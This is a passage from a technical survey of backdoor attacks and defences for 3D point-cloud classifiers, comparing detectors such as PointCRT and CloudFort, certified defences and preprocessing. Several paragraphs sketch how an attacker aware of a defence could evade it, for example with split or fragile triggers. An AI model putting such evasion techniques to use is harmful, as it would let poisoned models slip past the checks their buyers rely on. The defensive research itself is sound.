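$$\sum_{X\in D_s}\Big[h_s(X\cup\{c\})-\max_{k\ne s}h_k(X\cup\{c\})\Big]+\lambda\sum_{X\in D_s}d(c,X)$$

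where *h<sub>k</sub>* is the model's raw score for class *k*. The first sum falls as the correct class loses its lead over the best wrong class. The algorithm adjusts the weight *λ* as in the attack.

Distance alone produces false alarms, because clean models can have what Xiang and colleagues call intrinsic backdoors. When two classes are similar, a single point close to the objects of one may be enough to turn most of them into the other. Two clues distinguish this from an attack. The position tends to lie close to objects of the target class as well, and a separate search for each source object finds different positions, whereas an attacker's trigger gives all of them the same one. The detector combines these clues with distance:

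$$r(s)=w(s)\,\frac{r_t(s)}{r_s(s)}$$

Here *r<sub>s</sub>* and *r<sub>t</sub>* are the average distances from the position to the source and target objects. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the shared position agrees in direction with the separate ones. An attacked class with *r<sub>s</sub>* = 0.1, *r<sub>t</sub>* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.9 scores 2.7. A class with an intrinsic backdoor might have *r<sub>s</sub>* = 0.1, *r<sub>t</sub>* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.3, for a score of 0.3.

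To decide whether the highest score stands out, the detector sets aside all *J* classes that share its suspected target and fits a gamma distribution to the remaining scores. It then computes

$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{K-J}$$

where *K* is the number of classes and *G* is the share of the fitted distribution below the highest score. The exponent allows for the number of classes examined. With *K* = 40 and *J* = 2, *p* falls below 0.05 only if the score is in the top 0.13% of the distribution.

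Xiang and colleagues tested nine poisoned classifiers on ModelNet40 and nine clean ones. At a threshold of 0.05, the detector found eight of the nine attacks, named the right target class each time and raised no false alarms. It narrowly missed the sofa-to-monitor attack, with a *p* of 0.054. Their *p*-values for simpler scores show why the detector needs all three parts:

| Score | Attacks detected | False alarms |
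|---|---|---|
| 1/*r<sub>s</sub>* | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| *r<sub>t</sub>*/*r<sub>s</sub>* | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| *w*/*r<sub>s</sub>* | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| *w r<sub>t</sub>*/*r<sub>s</sub>* | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

None of the nine clean models raised a false alarm, but nine are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the models were independent, the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, and seven of them were PointNets trained in the same way, which makes independence doubtful.

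The experiment also gives some evidence on whether a backdoor for one source class spreads to others. In the night-stand-to-table attack, two source classes had unusually high scores for "table", although the attacker had poisoned only night stands.

The search can find only a position for an added point, so it cannot detect a trigger that is a rotation, a bend, an autoencoder's errors or a shift in intensity. Xiang and colleagues tested no such triggers. Even the ball of added points in *PointBA* could defeat the detector, because it works on objects from every class. Nearly all the classes would then share one suspected target, and the detector would exclude them, leaving almost no scores to fit.

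The evaluation also didn't include an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could use two clusters of points as the trigger and add correctly labeled training objects that contain only one of them. The model might then learn to react only when both clusters are present, and no single added point would reveal the backdoor.

A buyer who detects a backdoor still has no usable model. *CloudFort* points out that repairing the model requires finding the poisoned samples and retraining, which the buyer cannot do.

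### Damaging an input to see whether its label changes

An operator can test a suspicious input with STRIP, a method from image research that mixes the input with various clean samples. If the model labels a cloud "toilet" whether it is mixed with a car, a plant or a bed, a trigger is probably causing that label. Ning and colleagues found that STRIP separated ball-triggered inputs from clean ones but failed on SRBA, because mixing disrupts SRBA's trigger and the labels then vary as they do for clean inputs. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports that UAtt3D also resists STRIP.

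Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the label, gave similar results. In Ning and colleagues' tests, it located the ball trigger, but for SRBA it highlighted scattered points, as it does for clean objects.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PointCRT*, measure how much damage of each kind an input can take before its label changes. The method has four steps:

1. Apply one kind of corruption, such as noise, at increasing levels of severity.
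2. Record the lowest level at which the model's label changes.
3. Repeat with other kinds of corruption and collect the levels in a list.
4. Give the list to a separate classifier, which decides whether the input carries a trigger.

Suppose noise, missing points and distortion are each applied at five levels, and each score is the level at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does. An ordinary chair might score (3, 4, 3). A chair with a trigger ball might score (6, 2, 6), because the ball determines the label until deleting points removes it. The published code for *PointCRT* uses corruptions from ModelNet40-C, a damaged version of ModelNet40, and requires XGBoost, a library that combines many small decision trees and probably provides the separate classifier.

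The idea comes from work on images. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used it earlier the same year. Hu and colleagues found that image detectors worked badly on point clouds, and they report an improvement of 18% to 28% on ModelNet40.

To use PointCRT, the operator needs the labels that the model returns, but not access to its internals. According to *CloudFort*, the method also needs clean samples as a reference. It relies on clean objects responding similarly to corruption across different backdoored models, so a defender should be able to learn the normal pattern on one model and apply it to another.

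Hu and colleagues report an average AUC above 0.934 and an average F1 score above 0.864. The AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. A detector with these scores would still raise many false alarms where triggers are rare. For example, an F1 score of 0.864 could come from a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, in which the detector catches 86.4% of the triggered ones and wrongly flags 13.6% of the clean ones. If only one input in 1,000 carried a trigger, the same detector would wrongly flag about 136 clean inputs for each triggered input.

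The averages also hide differences between triggers. Wizwand's *Backdoor Attack Detection on 3D Point Cloud*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists these scores for PointCRT, dated March 2025:

| Attack | Trigger | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA-I | Ball | 0.959 | 0.975 |
| IRBA | Smooth bending | 0.940 | 0.958 |
| IBAPC | Frequency components of the whole object | 0.928 | 0.929 |
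| SPBA | Frequency components of curved patches | 0.878 | 0.879 |
| PointBA-O | 10° turn | 0.729 | 0.778 |

The detection results for PointCRT probably come from the paper that introduced SPBA and are worth checking against a second source. If they are right, PointCRT detects deformation triggers almost as well as ball triggers and has the most trouble with simple rotation triggers. A rotation trigger is a particular orientation, so a small extra rotation may change a triggered object's label about as easily as a clean object's.

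iBA and SRBA appeared after PointCRT. Ning and colleagues describe PointCRT but report no test against it in their main text. PointCRT may catch SRBA more easily than the other detectors do, because SRBA's trigger still works after the points' positions change. PointCRT flags inputs whose predicted label stays the same under almost any damage to the shape.

An attacker who knows about PointCRT could try to make the trigger more fragile, for example by adding moderately damaged triggered objects with correct labels to the training data. The model would then learn to stop predicting the target label at about the level of damage where it starts to misclassify clean objects. The summary of *PointCRT* mentions no test of such an attacker.

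### Deleting one region at a time

*CloudFort* aims to recover the correct label as well as detect the trigger. Its defender has no training data, no clean objects and no means of training, only the backdoored model and the input. The method has five steps:

1. Cut the space around the object into eight regions with three planes.
2. Delete the points in one region at a time, which gives eight reduced clouds.
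3. Repeat with the planes turned by 45° about each of the three axes, for a total of 32 reduced clouds in four groups.
4. Classify all 32. Assume a trigger if three groups contain conflicting labels and there are fewer than four different labels overall, or if all four groups conflict and there are fewer than five.
5. If there seems to be no trigger, keep the model's label for the whole cloud. Otherwise, choose the label whose number of votes is closest to four.

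Suppose a person carries a ball that causes the model to output "car". In each of the four groups, one of the eight deletions removes the ball, so "car" gets 28 votes and "person" gets four. Every group contains conflicting votes and there are only two labels, so the method treats the input as triggered and outputs "person".

The same rule can make a correct answer wrong. If a clean table gets 28 votes for "table" and one vote for "desk" in each group, the pattern is identical and the method outputs "desk". The defence also requires 33 classifications per object instead of one.

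*CloudFort* tests the method on ModelNet40 against optimised clusters of 32 points, for eight pairs of classes. One pair, car to plant, is an outlier. "Correct label recovered" is the share of triggered objects in the other seven pairs that got their true label back.

| Classifier | Attack success, seven pairs | Attack success, car to plant | Correct label recovered | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
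| PointNet | 0–14% | 94% | 75–100% | 79.4–82.3% |
| PointNet++ | 0–5% | 76% | 85–100% | 83.9–84.8% |
| DGCNN | 0–9% | 63% | 75–95% | 78.9–81.2% |

The paper's claim that the defence doesn't compromise clean accuracy seems doubtful. Xiang and colleagues' poisoned PointNets scored about 88.6% on the same dataset. If CloudFort's models were similarly accurate before the defence was applied, it lowered PointNet's accuracy by between 6 and 9 percentage points. Differences in training could account for part of the gap.

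A simpler version with only the first set of planes kept attack success at 15% or less for the seven pairs, but its clean accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 82.4%. The extra planes therefore mostly reduce the damage to clean objects.

*CloudFort* attributes the failure on cars to their similarity to plants. On a two-dimensional map of PointNet's features, one car lay among the plants. Attack success on cars was only 6% when the target was flower pots and 18% when it was bathtubs. One misplaced car is weak evidence, and the position of the trigger cluster could also explain the failure, because the attacker optimises it separately for each pair of classes. If the cutting planes split the cluster, part of it survives every deletion, and earlier tests showed that a few points can be enough to trigger the attack. Nearly all the reduced clouds would then be labelled "plant", and the method would treat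 the original cloud as clean.

An attacker who knows the method could exploit this by placing one cluster across the planes or two clusters on opposite sides of the object. *CloudFort* doesn't test either attack, or triggers based on deformations, reconstruction errors or intensity, which change points all over the object. Deleting an eighth of the object would leave most of such a trigger intact. SRBA, for instance, succeeds about 80% of the time when the attacker shifts the values of only 100 scattered points.

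### Guarantees against a limited number of changed points

Certified defences come with a proof that small changes to an input cannot alter its predicted label. Researchers designed them to stop test-time evasion, but some of the proofs also apply to backdoored models.

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies many small random samples of an object's points and takes the majority vote. If an attacker adds, moves or deletes only a few points, most samples contain none of the altered ones. The guarantee that the majority vote won't change applies to any classifier, but it has a small probability of being wrong because the sampling is random. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes that uncertainty by using a fixed rule to divide the points into groups.

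Suppose *PointCert*'s rule splits a point cloud into 100 groups, of which 70 vote "chair" and 20 vote "toilet". Each added point falls into one group, so it can change at most one vote. After 24 added points, "chair" still wins 46 to 44 in the worst case, even if the model has a backdoor and every group with a trigger point votes "toilet".

The guarantee could therefore cover a cluster of ten or twenty points. Moving a point can affect two groups, so the ball in *PointBA*, which replaces up to 51 points, would be harder to cover. A rotation or bend moves every point, so it exceeds any useful limit.

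Splitting or sampling a point cloud lowers accuracy because each group or sample contains few points. *CloudFort* reports that PointGuard often lowers accuracy on normal inputs by more than real applications can accept. A buyer who can't retrain the model would probably lose the most accuracy, since the model was trained on whole objects.

A method from 2026, FreqCert, deals with small movements of every point. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, group points by their main frequency component and again take a majority vote. Their first theorem guarantees stable groups as long as the total movement stays below

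$$R=\frac{g_{\min}\,\Delta\lambda}{4\sqrt{K}}$$

where *K* is the number of frequencies used (128), *g*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest margin by which any point belongs to its group, and Δ*λ* is the gap between two neighbouring frequencies. If the margin is 4 and the gap is 0.05, the limit is 0.0044 for the whole cloud, far less than a 10° turn. Stable groups are also not enough to stop a backdoor. The points within each group still move, and a backdoored classifier may react to exactly that movement.

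### Several attacks under one protocol

No shared test compares the reverse-engineering detector, PointCRT and CloudFort. *CloudFort* criticises the other two but doesn't run them on its own models. Ning and colleagues made the broadest comparison of attacks with preprocessing applied, poisoning 5% of the training set with each of five triggers.

Without preprocessing, the plain ball was one of the strongest attacks, with success rates of 93.1% to 100% across six classifiers and three datasets. Success rates were 62.8% to 99.5% for the 10° turn and 59.3% to 96.1% for IRBA. The ranking changed once the victim preprocessed the training data. The table shows attack success for PointNet on KITTI, and each row also applies the preprocessing steps from the rows above it.

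| Preprocessing | Ball | 10° turn | IRBA | MirrorAttack | SRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 62.8% | 74.3% | 86.1% | 98.7% |
| Outlier removal | 0.03% | 61.7% | 70.8% | 75.4% | 99.2% |
| Turn of up to 20° about one axis | 0.4% | 1.0% | 70.7% | 75.9% | 99.5% |
| Turns of up to 360° about all axes | 4.3% | 1.3% | 50.3% | 11.1% | 99.8% |
| Scaling, shift, deletion and jitter | 4.5% | 1.5% | 21.6% | 3.8% | 99.6% |

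Two routine steps are thus enough to stop the ball and rotation triggers. With the full set, clean accuracy was 6 to 7 percentage points lower for four of the attacks and 12 points lower for MirrorAttack.

The protocol favours SRBA because none of its steps alters intensity and its 5% poisoning rate is too low for IRBA to be fully effective. The other comparisons of several triggers have a similar weakness because they come from papers that introduce their own attacks. No group without an attack or defence to promote appears to have published such a comparison.

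Results for the same trigger also vary widely between papers. Outlier removal cut the ball trigger's success rate to 0.03% in Ning and colleagues' test, but in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* the ball still succeeded 50.5% of the time on DGCNN after a filter that counted 65 neighbours. That ball sat in the middle of the cube, where the object's own points may have shielded it from the filter. The dataset, classifier and filter settings also differed.
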